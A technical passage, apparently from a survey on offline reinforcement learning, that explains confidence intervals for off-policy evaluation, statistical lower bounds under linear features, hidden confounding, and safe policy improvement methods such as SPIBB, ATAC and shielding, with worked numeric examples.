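Rare actions are an even bigger problem for methods that reweight whole runs, because the weights multiply over the steps. According to a formula from Chen, Zhuang and colleagues for independent steps, an average squared weight of 1.05 per step grows to about 130 after 100 steps.

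### Which causes more data can remove

Each column of the table above corresponds to a class of candidate value functions. Without an assumption, the class contains every pair of means between 0 and 1. With the assumption, it contains only pairs whose means differ by at most 0.1. The larger class does not widen the gap for A, because the records determine A's mean, but it allows any mean between 0 and 1 for B. An overly rich class therefore widens the gap mainly where data are scarce.

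If the class is wrong, the interval may be narrow and miss the true value. Suppose the true mean of B is 0.2, so the policy's value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. With 10,000 records, the interval under the assumption runs from 0.566 to 0.634, which does not contain 0.52. With a million records and the same average, it runs from 0.579 to 0.621, which is narrower and still does not contain 0.52. The interval without the assumption, 0.469 to 0.691, contains the true value.

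In long problems, several of these causes usually act together. Steier splits the error under a wrong class into approximation, estimation and coverage parts, and notes that nobody has worked out precisely how the three trade off against each other. For linear classes, he suggests a partial test, which is to fit value functions on some of the data and check whether the Bellman errors on the rest grow with the horizon. If they do, the class is probably wrong, though the test can detect a misfit only where there is data.

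| Cause | Effect of more records from the same policy | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Halves with four times the records | |
| Rarely logged actions | Shrinks slowly | Logging those actions on purpose |
| Actions never logged | None | New data, or an assumption |
| Over-rich class | Helps only where records exist | A smaller class, if there is a reason for it |
| Wrong class | Narrows the interval around a wrong value | A different class |
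| Hidden variables behind the logged choices | None | Recording them, choosing actions at random, or limiting their influence |

### Why a correct linear class may not be enough

Sampling error can also be much harder to reduce than the first row suggests. A common way to restrict the class is to describe each state-action pair by d measured numbers, called features, and assume that the Q-function is a weighted sum of them. In a one-step problem, if the features in the data vary in every direction, ordinary regression estimates the weights with a squared error that shrinks like d/n.

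Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that this does not hold for long horizons. They assume that the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear in known features and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Even so, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can take on the order of (d/2)^H records, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps.

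The construction is easiest to follow with d = 8. Each step has four ordinary states and one special state, and there are two actions. In an ordinary state, one action leads to the next step's special state, and the other leads to the next step's ordinary state of the same kind. The special state always leads to the next special state. The log contains every ordinary state with both actions equally often, and never contains a special state.

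The features of the special state are half the sum of the features of the four ordinary states under the first action. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value is half the sum of their four values, or twice their average. Since the first action leads to the next special state, the value doubles at every step back from the end.

At the last step, a coin flip gives the ordinary states a reward of 1 or −1. If the coin is fair, all values are zero. If its average reward is 1/1,024 and there are 10 steps, the doublings make the value at the starting state, which is special, equal to 1. Only the logged coin flips can distinguish the two environments. Telling the biased coin from a fair one takes about a million flips. With 20 steps, a smaller bias is enough to produce a value of 1, and detecting it takes about a trillion flips. With a smaller log, any interval that is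 valid in both environments must usually contain both 0 and 1.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that learning a good policy can be hard even when the data aren't missing any special states. In its examples, the data cover everything that any policy can reach, with a largest ratio of at most 16, and the class contains only two candidate functions, which include the Q-function of every policy. Any algorithm may still need a number of records proportional to the cube root of the number of states, or on the order of 10¹⁰ records for an environment with 10³⁰ states. The result extends to policy evaluation.

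That construction is hard because the data include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. If the data come from actual policies, the requirement is milder. It grows with the number of states, exponentially in the coverage ratio, or exponentially in the effective horizon, whichever gives the smallest requirement.

For discounted problems, Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021) found in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the number of samples required can be exponential in dγ² whenever dγ² is greater than 1, where d is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, this condition holds for every problem with at least two features.

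Stronger assumptions avoid these results. Wang, Foster and Kakade bound the squared error by a product of distribution-shift factors, one per step, which is useful if the target policy stays close to the data. With a factor of 1.1 per step, the product is 2.6 after 10 steps but about 14,000 after 100. Another sufficient condition is completeness, which requires every Bellman update of a function in the class to stay in the class. As Foster and colleagues point out, adding a single function to a complete class can break completeness, so a larger class is not necessarily safer.

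Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, avoid assuming completeness by using whole recorded runs instead of separate records. They assume a known behavior policy, coverage of everything that any policy can reach, and Q-functions that are linear for every policy. Their upper limit on the number of runs needed grows in proportion to C⁵H⁷d³/ε², where C is the coverage ratio and ε the allowed error. For C = 2, H = 10, d = 5 and ε = 1, with total reward between 0 and 10, that is 40 billion runs before constants and logarithms. The limit is polynomial but too large to be practical in this example, although a real problem may need far fewer runs.

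### Coverage when values are linear

These results describe worst cases, but an evaluator has one log and one policy. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) derive a number that measures how hard a given case is, assuming only that the target policy's Q-function is linear in the features.

A small example shows what the number must capture. A process begins in a warm-up state, moves to a steady state after one step and stays there, with γ = 0.8. The log contains only warm-up records. There is a single feature, equal to x in the warm-up state and 1 in the steady state. If the steady state is worth θ, the warm-up state is therefore worth xθ. With a warm-up reward of r, the Bellman equation gives xθ = r + 0.8θ, so the value at the start is

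xθ = r × x/(x − 0.8)

The evaluator estimates r from the log, and the formula multiplies any error in r by x/(x − 0.8).

| x | Multiplier on the error in r | Feature-dynamics coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 0.85 | 17 | 11.6 |
| 0.81 | 81 | 262 |
| 0.8 | undefined | infinite |

At x = 0.8, the warm-up reward is zero whatever θ is, so even an infinite log contains no information about the value. Foster and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Amortila and co-authors with showing that this failure can occur with only two states. The features in the log look almost the same in every row.

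The last column is the coverage number of Amortila and colleagues. To compute it, they find the matrix B that best predicts the next features from the current ones across the log. Starting from the average feature vector at the beginning of a run, they apply B repeatedly, add up the discounted results and multiply by 1 − γ. This gives a vector μ, the average features that the linear model predicts for the policy. With Σ the average of the feature vectors' outer products over the data, the coverage number is

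C = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

The gap is large when the predicted features point in directions that the logged data barely covers. In the construction of Wang, Foster and Kakade, the true features of the special state stay the same size, but the predicted ones double in size at every step, so the errors grow exponentially.

The error of LSTDQ, a standard method that solves the linear Bellman equation directly, is then at most a constant times

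V_max/(1−γ) × √(C × ln(1/δ)/n)

plus terms that shrink faster, where V_max is the largest possible total reward. An evaluator can read the two causes separately: n gives the amount of data and C how relevant they are.

When every state-action pair has its own feature, C is the quantity in Zanette and Wainwright's bound that was 1.01 for the factory's repair policy and about 5,300 for the never-repair policy. When the class is complete, C agrees with the standard measure for linear problems, which uses the features that the policy visits. Unlike the property of the equation's matrix that earlier analyses relied on, C does not change when the features are rescaled, for instance by switching units.

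Amortila and colleagues also prove a version that uses a C computed from the log, with an extra factor of about √d. Neither version specifies the constant, so an evaluator can use C to judge how hard a case is but needs another method to compute the interval. Both versions also require the Q-function to be linear, and an evaluator cannot use C to check this.

### Hidden reasons behind the logged choices

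Everything so far assumes that the recorded state includes whatever influenced both the action and the outcome. Medical records often leave some of this out. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, without writing that down, the treated patients would do well partly because they were strong. Statisticians call this hidden confounding, and more records would make the estimated average outcome more precise without removing the bias.

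The marginal sensitivity model limits how strong such hidden influence can be. For each patient, the odds of treatment given the recorded facts and the odds given both the recorded and hidden facts can differ by at most a factor of Γ, the sensitivity parameter. With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, a patient whose chance of treatment is 50% based on the records has a true chance between 33% and 67%.

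*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on a policy's value under this model. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no tighter bounds are valid under the same assumption. Let e be the share of patients who received the treatment. For the upper bound, the highest 1/(1+Γ) of the observed outcomes get weight e + Γ(1−e), and the rest get e + (1−e)/Γ. The lower bound gives the larger weight to the lowest 1/(1+Γ) instead.

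Suppose half the patients received the drug and their outcomes were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The evaluator wants to estimate the average outcome if everyone had received the drug. With Γ = 2, the highest third of outcomes gets a weight of 1.5 and the rest get 0.75, which gives an upper bound of 0.58.

| Γ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
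| 3 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| no limit | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

These gaps are for unlimited data, so they depend only on Γ. Estimates from a real log also have sampling error. In the last row, the untreated half of the patients could have had any average outcome from 0 to 1 under the drug, as with the unlogged treatment B at the clinic.

The log does not determine Γ. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, describe two ways to choose it. One is to leave out each recorded variable in turn, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume that the hidden variables matter about as much. The other uses separate evidence. For a job-training study whose organizers had randomly decided who was eligible, they computed a lower bound from the random assignment, then chose the smallest Γ for which the sensitivity model's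 lower bound was no higher.

Hess and colleagues tested how a wrong Γ affects policies chosen by their worst-case bound. In simulations with a true Γ of 7, they tried values from 1 to 100, and their policies did better than those from a standard method that ignores confounding, even at 100. This caution lowers performance when confounding is weak. At a true Γ of 2, the standard methods improved on random treatment by about 1.3 points and theirs by about 1.1. At a true Γ of 10, the standard methods improved on it by about 0.06 points and theirs by about 0.64.

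Their bounds cover single decisions. For sequences of decisions, they refer to an earlier method by Bruns-Smith and Zhou, whose bounds are not sharp when there are more than two actions.

### Testing intervals where the true value is known

To test an interval method, researchers use a simulator or a dataset in which they can compute the true policy value. They draw many datasets, compute an interval from each and count how often the interval contains the true value. This share is usually called coverage, but "hit rate" avoids confusion with coverage of states and actions. A 95% interval should have a hit rate of at least 95%. Researchers must also report the intervals' widths, since the widest possible interval always contains the true value.

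The hit rate is an estimate. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which evaluates ways of choosing among several answers from a language model, gives a standard error of 0.013 for a 95% hit rate over 300 repetitions. *PERRY* (2025) uses 50 repetitions, which raises the standard error to about 0.03. With 50 repetitions, a method whose true hit rate is 90% could easily have a measured rate of 95%. For comparisons of several policies, the Best-of-N paper also computes a stricter rate, which counts a repetition as a hit only if every interval contains its true value.

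*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) scored 2,160 nominal 95% bootstrap intervals for each of four common methods on one-step problems.

| Method | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Model of the outcomes only | 89% |
| Outcome model plus importance weights | 95% |
| Importance weights | 96% |
| Importance weights rescaled to average 1 | 98% |

The outcome model's intervals looked the most precise, with a median width of 12% of the policy value, against 20% for the rescaled weights. They missed the true value too often because the bootstrap kept the fitted model fixed and so left out the uncertainty in fitting it. Coverage for the importance-weighted intervals fell to 89% in one group of datasets, which the benchmark's separate check for fragile weights had also flagged.

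The resampling method also matters for sequences of decisions. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which resampling single transitions gave poor results because it ignored the dependence between steps of the same run. Resampling whole runs preserves that dependence but requires complete runs. The paper's method instead estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from counts, generates new datasets of runs from this model, and recomputes the estimate on each. In the paper's simulations, this gave tighter intervals than existing methods in most settings.

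Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and a generated run can contain only what is in the log. On the factory log, the generated runs would repeat the lucky record, just as an ensemble does.

An interval that usually contains the true value in simulation may do so less often on the evaluator's own problem. Simulators usually record everything that influenced the actions, so tests on them don't show how the interval performs under hidden confounding. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that nearly all interval methods assume a target policy fixed in advance. If the evaluator first uses the log to find the best policy, the interval may miss that policy's true value more often.

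### When a narrow interval misleads

The main objection to relying on the gap is that it measures uncertainty only within the assumptions. A false assumption can also produce a narrow interval, which people read as strong evidence. Relying on the gap also gives evaluators an incentive to add assumptions until the interval is narrow enough to be useful.

In the yeast experiment of Khan and colleagues, with 1,000 records and a smoothness limit of L = 1, which was probably too strict, the fitted averages still satisfied the limit in 78.5% of samples. In those samples, the interval contained the true value only about half the time, compared with 75% with no smoothness assumption.

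An evaluator can detect some false assumptions, for instance when the upper and lower envelopes cross or when the lower end of a minimax interval exceeds its upper end. These checks work only if the data conflict with the assumption, and at the clinic, records of A cannot conflict with an assumption about B, however many there are.

Defenders of intervals reply that an evaluator can vary the assumption and report all the results. For the clinic with 10,000 records, the report would look like this:

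| Largest allowed difference between A and B | Interval for J |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 to 0.614 |
| 0.1 | 0.566 to 0.634 |
| 0.3 | 0.526 to 0.674 |
| 0.4 | 0.506 to 0.691 |
| no limit | 0.469 to 0.691 |

J exceeds 0.55 as long as the two treatments differ by at most 0.18 on average. A doctor can judge from experience with similar drugs whether the difference is that small, but would find a bare interval much harder to judge. Khan and colleagues recommend varying L in this way. They also describe assumptions that experts may find easier to judge than a slope, such as the assumption that outcomes only get worse as a patient's risk score rises.

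The reply is convincing only if the evaluator reports the whole range, including the rows that leave the question open. It also does not settle which row is right. Someone has to decide how much confounding is plausible, using knowledge from outside the log. In the job-training study, Jin and colleagues found that a standard method, which assumes no hidden confounding, recommends training for nearly everyone. As they allowed for more confounding, the recommendation narrowed to people with more education and lower previous earnings.

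## Deciding whether a new policy is safely better than the old one

An organization that learns a policy from its records usually has another policy in use already, and it must decide whether to switch. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, state this problem, called safe policy improvement, as follows. Given a dataset, a baseline policy π_b and two numbers ζ and δ, find a policy π such that

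J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ

The number ζ is the largest loss the organization will accept, and δ is the chance that an unrepresentative dataset leads to a larger loss. Keeping the baseline always meets this condition, so a useful method must also find improvements when the data support them.

### Why separate intervals can hide an improvement

The simplest test is whether the new policy's lower bound is above the old policy's upper bound. If it is, and both bounds are valid, the new policy must be better. But a new policy can be better without passing this test.

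Suppose that both policies lead to the same state and behave identically from then on. The old policy earns 1 on the way there and the new one earns 2, so the new policy is better by exactly 1, whatever the state's value. But if the data show only that the state's value lies between 0 and 10, the values of the old and new policies are in [1, 11] and [2, 12]. These intervals overlap almost completely, so the test fails.

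The test fails because it compares the new policy in the world where the state is worth 0 with the old policy in the world where it is worth 10. Only one of those worlds can be real. Bounding the difference directly means computing J(π) − J(π_b) in each possible world and taking the lowest and highest results. The table shows how this works if the new policy reaches the uncertain state in only some of its runs, and otherwise stops after earning its 2:

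| Runs in which the new policy reaches the state | New policy's value | Difference from separate intervals | Difference bounded directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 to 12 | −9 to 11 | exactly 1 |
| 90% | 2 to 11 | −9 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| 80% | 2 to 10 | −9 to 9 | −1 to 1 |
| 0% | 2 | −9 to 1 | −9 to 1 |

Direct bounding helps to the extent that the policies share the uncertainty. In the last row they share none, and the two methods agree. The cancellation also requires both policies to act the same way after reaching the state. If they don't, the state can have a different value under each policy, and the two unknown values need not cancel.

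The direct interval for the difference in value cannot be wider than the one built from separate intervals. In every environment consistent with the data, the difference is at least the new policy's lower bound minus the old policy's upper bound, and at most the new policy's upper bound minus the old policy's lower bound. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) states this for the tightest possible intervals in one-step problems where a published dataset merges patients or users with different histories. In such a dataset, both policy values can be uncertain while their difference is known exactly. The paper's formula for the direct interval assumes that the behavior policy treated everyone within a merged group the same way.

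Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give an example where the optimal policy fails the simple test. The optimal policy is better than the baseline by 1 in both possible worlds, but its lower bound is −9 and the baseline's upper bound is 10. They also point out that the baseline may fail the test against itself when the uncertainty is large.

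Sampling error can also cancel. Suppose a hospital chose between two treatments by coin flip for 1,000 patients and recorded whether each treatment succeeded. The old and new policies agree on 90% of patients, whose treatments succeed half the time. For the other 10%, the new policy's choice succeeds 70% of the time and the old policy's choice 30%. The new policy's true value is therefore 0.52, and the old policy's is 0.48.

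Importance sampling scores each patient 2 if the treatment succeeded and was the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates the policy's value. If we bound the two policies' values separately, with both bounds holding together 95% of the time, the margins add up to about 0.107. The new policy passes the test only if its estimated gain exceeds this total, which almost never happens when the true gain is 0.04. If we instead subtract the two policies' scores for each patient, the difference is zero for the 90% of patients on whom the policies agree. The 95% margin for the average difference is then only 0.023, and the new policy passes about 88% of the time.

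### Testing one candidate on data held back

A new policy can also be compared with a fixed number. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a performance floor, such as the average return of a policy that has been running for years. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
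2. Use the training set to choose one candidate, the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass the test.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's value from the test set, using importance sampling.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise return nothing, and the old policy stays in place.

If the lower bound is valid, the probability of returning a policy below the floor is at most δ. To limit the influence of huge weights, Thomas and colleagues cap the weighted returns at a cutoff, which they choose using a twentieth of the data. With returns scaled to be non-negative, capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. They also tried a t-test and a bootstrap, which give tighter bounds but hold only approximately. In 100,000 simulated trials on skewed data with δ =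 5%, the capping method's bound never exceeded the true mean, while the bootstrap's did about 5% of the time.

In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the cutoff method could safely improve the policy with 900 runs. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the old policy reduced this to 400. A version that repeatedly deploys a better policy and collects more runs with it needed as few as 50 when using the bootstrap. It wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of Mountain Car trials, and never in a grid task or a marketing task based on real customer data.

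The floor in these experiments was an estimate of the old policy's performance, and δ does not account for errors in that estimate. The method also works less well on long runs because it uses importance sampling.

### Choosing among many candidates

Step 2 matters because searching for a good policy can invalidate the test. Suppose an analyst compares 20 candidates with the baseline, and all of them are exactly as good as the baseline. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a 95% test, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The analyst would then deploy a policy that is no better than the baseline and report 95% confidence that it is better. The chance of a false pass is lower if some candidates are worse than the baseline.

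One remedy is the held-out test set of Thomas and colleagues. Only one candidate is tested, and the test data played no part in choosing it, so the chance of a wrong pass is back to 5%. Another remedy is a stricter level for each test. With 20 candidates, testing each at 0.25% instead of 5% keeps the total chance of a wrong pass at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. This is the Bonferroni correction. For large samples, the costs are:

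| Procedure | Chance of a wrong pass | Margin, relative to a single test on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tests at 5% | up to 64% if independent | 1 |
| One candidate chosen on a fifth of the data, tested on the rest | at most 5% | 1.12 |
| 20 tests at 0.25% | at most 5% | 1.71 |

With the held-out test, a fifth of the data may not be enough to find the best candidate, and a poor candidate can fail the test even though a better one would have passed. The Bonferroni correction avoids this problem, but offsetting its wider margin takes about 2.9 times as many records.

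*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole dataset both to choose a policy and to test it. It makes the choice stable, meaning that changing one record barely changes the probability of choosing any given policy. The choice then cannot depend much on noise in the data, so a modest correction keeps the confidence bounds valid. The method covers one-step decisions and can protect several outcomes at once, for example by increasing user retention without increasing text-message costs. On real text-message data, Cho, Pop and colleagues report up to 300% better detection of policies that meet the requirements and up to 150% larger gains than methods with the same guarantees.

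Repeating the whole procedure can also raise the chance of accepting a policy below the floor at least once. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that this chance is at most 2δ over any number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ for k rounds. With δ = 5% and ten rounds, the bound is 50%, not 10%.

A new policy may also fail the test because it changes too much at once, including decisions for which the data provide little evidence. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) let a policy abstain in such cases and leave the decision to the baseline. Their algorithm uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and others that are nearly as good. Each of these near-best policies then abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one. The algorithm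 uses the remaining data to choose among the abstaining policies, with a small bonus for abstaining.

Finally, a test set gives a lower bound on the difference between this combined policy and the baseline. The bound is tighter when the two policies disagree on fewer people, as in the hospital example. Since the best bonus is unknown, Sawarni and colleagues try five values between 0 and 0.20, test each policy at the 1% level instead of 5%, and return the first that passes.

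In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, this method accepted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, including two versions of Thomas and colleagues' method, and its average gains were larger. With 500 or fewer records, it was better to take the policy with the highest estimated value and test it once. This method applies only to single decisions between two treatments.

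### The worst case of the difference

For a sequence of decisions, Petrik and colleagues search for a policy that is better than the baseline in every possible world. They estimate transition probabilities from the data, and their set of possible worlds contains every transition model within a given distance of the estimate. Their method, robust baseline regret, chooses

the policy π with the highest value of: minimum over worlds of [J(π) − J(π_b)]

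The baseline scores zero in every world, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. The set contains the true world with probability at least 1 − δ, and when it does, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline.

The chosen policy may need to be random. Suppose there are two possible worlds and two ways to change the baseline. The first change gains 1 in world 1 and nothing in world 2, and the second does the reverse. Each change alone guarantees a gain of 0, but choosing between them by coin flip guarantees an expected gain of ½.

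Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when π is fixed and only the worst world has to be found. Computing a lower envelope for one policy is easier, because interval value iteration can do it state by state. With two policies, making a state worse lowers both values. Whether this raises or lowers the difference between them depends on how often each policy visits the state, which depends on the worst cases chosen for other states.

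Their approximation assumes that the transitions for the baseline's own actions are known exactly. Then J(π_b) is the same in every world, and the problem reduces to finding the policy with the highest lower bound, which is easy. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline collected the data, because the data then contains many records of the baseline's actions. In the factory log from earlier, the repair policy is worth exactly 20 and the never-repair policy is worth between 3⅓ and 30. Never repairing could therefore be worse by as much as 16⅔ or better by as much as 10, so the factory should keep repairing.

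The approximation was tested on a simulation of customers using a website and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. It improved on the baseline even with few samples. With that little data, the other methods mostly returned the baseline, and those that trusted the estimated model sometimes did much worse. The approximation did best in most of the battery comparisons, though these averaged only five runs.

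Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that the approximation fails when the baseline is random. If the baseline gives every action a nonzero probability, the approximation treats every transition as known, even those recorded only once, and relies entirely on the estimated model.

### Relative pessimism

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the difference using a class of candidate Q-functions instead of a set of worlds. Their algorithm, ATAC, trains two neural networks against each other. The critic represents a candidate Q-function f, and the actor represents the policy π. The baseline is the behavior policy that collected the data. For each f, define

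A(f) = average over the log of [f(s,π) − f(s,a)]

where a is the recorded action and f(s,π) is the average of f over the actions π would take. This measures how much better π's actions look than the recorded ones, according to f. The critic minimizes A(f) + β × (squared Bellman error of f), where β is a setting that the user chooses. The actor then changes π to increase A(f), and the process repeats.

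With unlimited data, A(f) is a lower bound on the improvement for any β. A standard result called the performance difference lemma gives

(1−γ) × (J(π) − J(π_b)) = A(Q^π)

The critic could choose Q^π, and its total would then be exactly A(Q^π) because the Bellman error of Q^π is zero. The f it chooses gives a total no higher than this. Since the Bellman error term cannot be negative, A(f) is at most A(Q^π), which is the true improvement times 1 − γ.

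If π is the behavior policy, A(f) is zero for every f, because π's actions and the recorded actions have the same average value. The actor can therefore always reach a lower bound of zero by copying the behavior policy, so the policy with the highest lower bound can't be worse than the behavior policy. This is relative pessimism, in which the critic takes the worst case of the difference from the behavior policy instead of the worst case of the policy's own value.

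The proof requires the policy class to contain the behavior policy and the candidate class to contain Q^π. With N records, the possible loss against the behavior policy is on the order of

V_max/(1−γ) × √(d/N) + β × V_max² × d/((1−γ)N)

plus an error from imperfect training, where d measures the size of the two classes. The loss from limited data shrinks to zero as long as β grows more slowly than N. At β = 0, the critic ignores the rewards, and ATAC imitates the behavior policy. A user can therefore start with β = 0 and raise it gradually while testing each policy in practice. To guarantee results close to the best policy that the data cover, β has to grow like N^(2/3).

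Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots, on which an expert policy scores about 100. They also ran a version that takes the worst case of the policy's own value (absolute pessimism). The scores are medians over ten training runs:

| Dataset | Behavior policy | ATAC | Absolute version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, records from early training | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 |
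| Hopping robot, mediocre and expert records | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Two-legged running robot, mediocre and expert records | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

In the middle two rows, the absolute version did worse than the behavior policy, even though Cheng and colleagues had chosen its β by testing in the simulator. On one hopping-robot dataset, ATAC beat the behavior policy for every β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow range. The guarantee did not carry over to practice in the last row, where no method beat the human demonstrations and ATAC fell far short of them. One possible reason is that people's actions depend on more than the recorded state, in which case no policy in the class can match them.

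### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), the method of Laroche and colleagues, avoids computing an interval for the difference. It changes the baseline only where there are enough records. The user sets a threshold, N_min, and the algorithm does the following at each state:

1. For every action with fewer than N_min records, keep the baseline's probability.
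2. Give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated Q-value.

For example, suppose the baseline takes four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and only the last two have enough records. The new policy keeps the same probabilities for the first two and takes the better of the last two with probability 0.7. The algorithm then recomputes the Q-values in the estimated model and repeats until nothing changes.

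In the factory log, someone ran a worn machine on 1 of 4,000 occasions. With a threshold of 10 samples, SPIBB would keep that probability at 1 in 4,000, however lucky the outcome of that run, whereas Q-learning switched entirely to running worn machines.

Laroche and colleagues prove that the new policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no worse than the baseline by more than

ζ = 4V_max/(1−γ) × √((2/N_min) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − (estimated gain)

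where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. This guarantee is very weak at the thresholds they use. Their main test was a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, the first term is about 128, although no policy can earn more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million records.

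The evidence for small thresholds is therefore experimental. On the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each with every method, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%. Q-learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst results were far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets. This happened because the baseline rarely took some actions, leaving a few with only one or two records.

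A robust method that maximizes the lower bound on the policy's own value did worse than Q-learning. Its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never sent it toward the goal. Subtracting a penalty for rarely seen actions worked well on average with a penalty weight of 0.003 but not 0.002 or 0.004, and some of the resulting policies still did worse than the baseline on small datasets.

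One variant of SPIBB lets the new policy take a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. It has no proven guarantee, but it outperformed the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, and in most experiments it was safer and better than the original SPIBB. In random environments with 50 states, only the SPIBB methods were safe when the baseline was already good. When the baseline was poor, the SPIBB methods were too cautious on small datasets, and Q-learning did better.

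Laroche and colleagues extended SPIBB to continuous states by replacing the counts with a sum of similarities to nearby records. In a simulated helicopter task, the method's average result beat the baseline at thresholds of 1 or more, and the average of its worst 10% of runs beat the baseline at thresholds of 8 or more. A standard deep Q-learning method did worse than the baseline.

### Getting more from the same records

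Engelen and colleagues reduce the number of state-action pairs at which SPIBB has to copy the baseline by pooling the records of pairs known to have the same transition probabilities. Many problems have such pairs. For example, a robot may be equally likely to slip on every icy square. If 40 squares have five records each, a threshold of 200 would normally rule out changes on all of them, but their pooled count of 200 is enough to allow changes.

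They also remove actions that cannot be optimal, using an upper and a lower value that require no data. The lower value assumes every action leads to its worst possible next state, and the upper value assumes the best one. In one of their examples, an action's upper value is about −182 in a state whose lower value is 0, so the optimal policy never takes it. Computing these values requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

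In experiments with 1,024 random seeds, pooling and pruning each reached the same performance with about 100 times less data in some environments. Pooling helped in four of the five environments and pruning in two. A more precise pruning method took six hours to check a single state-action pair.

The risk of pooling is that one bad estimate affects many pairs at once. In three environments, the worst runs fell further below the baseline with pooling than without it. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 largely fixed this. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss was within the allowed ζ, but this is weak reassurance because ζ was about 2,895 for Taxi, where the standard reward for delivering a passenger is 20.

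### When the baseline itself is unsafe

In all of these methods, "safe" means earning at least about as much reward as the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a policy can still enter dangerous states, especially if the baseline does. They add a shield, a rule that forbids certain actions before the improvement step begins.

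The user lists the unsafe states, target states and possible transitions. Galesloot and colleagues then compute an interval for each transition probability, which gives an interval model of the kind described earlier. For every state and action, they calculate the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the best later actions. The shield forbids an action if this probability is below a threshold.

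The margin for each transition probability comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with δ divided by the total number of possible transitions. With δ = 0.05, 100 possible transitions and 400 records of a state-action pair, the margin is about 0.10. An action that leads to an unsafe state in 2% of its records could then do so up to 12% of the time, so it would fail a 95% safety threshold. With 10,000 records, the margin is 0.02, and the action could pass.

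SPIBB then improves the baseline using only the actions that the shield allows. On four benchmarks, adding the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case performance over ordinary SPIBB, especially with little data. The guarantee of improvement applies only within the shielded problem, so the new policy is not guaranteed to match an unsafe baseline that earns more reward by taking actions the shield forbids.

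## How bracketing compares with pessimistic and conservative learning

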